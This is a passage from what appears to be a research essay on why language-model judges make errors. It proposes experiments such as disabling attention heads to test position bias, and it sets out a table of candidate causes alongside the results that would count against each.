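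Editing a judge's activations requires its weights but not its training checkpoints. Mukherjee and Sitaram switched off the attention heads responsible for much of the position bias, and separately tested a prompt that warned against the bias. Combining the two interventions would test premise three more directly. Researchers would measure the bias with an ordinary prompt and with the best available prompt, each with the heads on and off. As a control, they would also switch off randomly chosen heads.

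Suppose swapping the answers changes 20 verdicts in 100 with the ordinary prompt and 8 with the best one. If switching off the heads while using the best prompt lowers the number only from 8 to 7, either the prompt has already offset what those heads do or the remaining bias comes from elsewhere. If the number falls to 1 and accuracy rises, those heads were producing errors the prompt could not prevent, as the premise predicts. Accuracy must be measured too because removing length bias in Mukherjee and Sitaram's tests did not bring the verdicts closer to human ones.

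The table lists what each candidate cause predicts. Several causes can affect the same judge, so a cause may still contribute even if a result suggests it isn't the main one.

| Candidate cause | Pattern it predicts | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge cannot solve the problem | Errors cluster on hard items and fall when the prompt contains the answer | Errors persist with the correct answer in the prompt |
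| Familiar text | The judge favours predictable text, whoever wrote it | Self-preference remains between answers that are equally predictable to the judge |
| Reading order | Switching off the components that carry order information reduces the bias, most of all on close pairs | Switching them off does no more than switching off random components |
| Style learned from human preferences | The bias jumps after preference training and varies with the data | The bias is as strong before that training |
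| A better judgement inside than in the answer | A probe beats the verdicts on new benchmarks without new labels | The probe works only on benchmarks like the one it learned from |
| The service that runs the judge | Replies to identical requests vary more when the server is busy | They vary as much on a quiet server |
| Unclear criteria | A shared definition brings the judge and the raters together | They still differ after using the same definition |
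| Divided opinion | Errors cluster on items that divide people | Errors are as common where nearly everyone agrees |
| Unrepresentative test items | The judge does well on the validation texts and badly on the texts it later grades | It does equally badly on both |

### Whether local validation is enough

Many teams don't need to know why a judge makes mistakes. They can label a few hundred of their own cases, try several judges and prompts, keep the best combination and correct its average score. Messing recommends a small pilot study of this kind, using the factors that will vary in practice. This is good advice for a company that grades customer service replies and has experienced staff to label them.

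The advice is harder to follow when conditions keep changing. The safety judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did little better than chance on responses that another judge had flagged. Using a model with the same name doesn't guarantee stable results either. In Zhu and Zhang's next-day test, some rankings changed even though all the recorded details of the service stayed the same. Teams can respond by labelling new samples regularly, but if they know the cause of the errors, they can better choose when to do so. If the judge fails because it lacks knowledge, new labels matter most when the questions get harder. If it rewards a certain style, they matter most when a new model writes differently.

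Local validation also needs trustworthy labels, which may not exist for the alignment research that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Evaluators would then have to predict how the judge will behave on tasks nobody can check, based partly on tasks with known answers and on an explanation of why the judge fails.

That reply works only if explanations carry over from one judge or task to another. Researchers could test this on a newly released judge. Before anyone labels its verdicts, one group would use the proposed cause to predict which items it will get wrong, and another would predict them from a list of the previous judge's errors. If the list predicted the errors as well as the cause did, the money would be better spent on labels for the specific judge and task.
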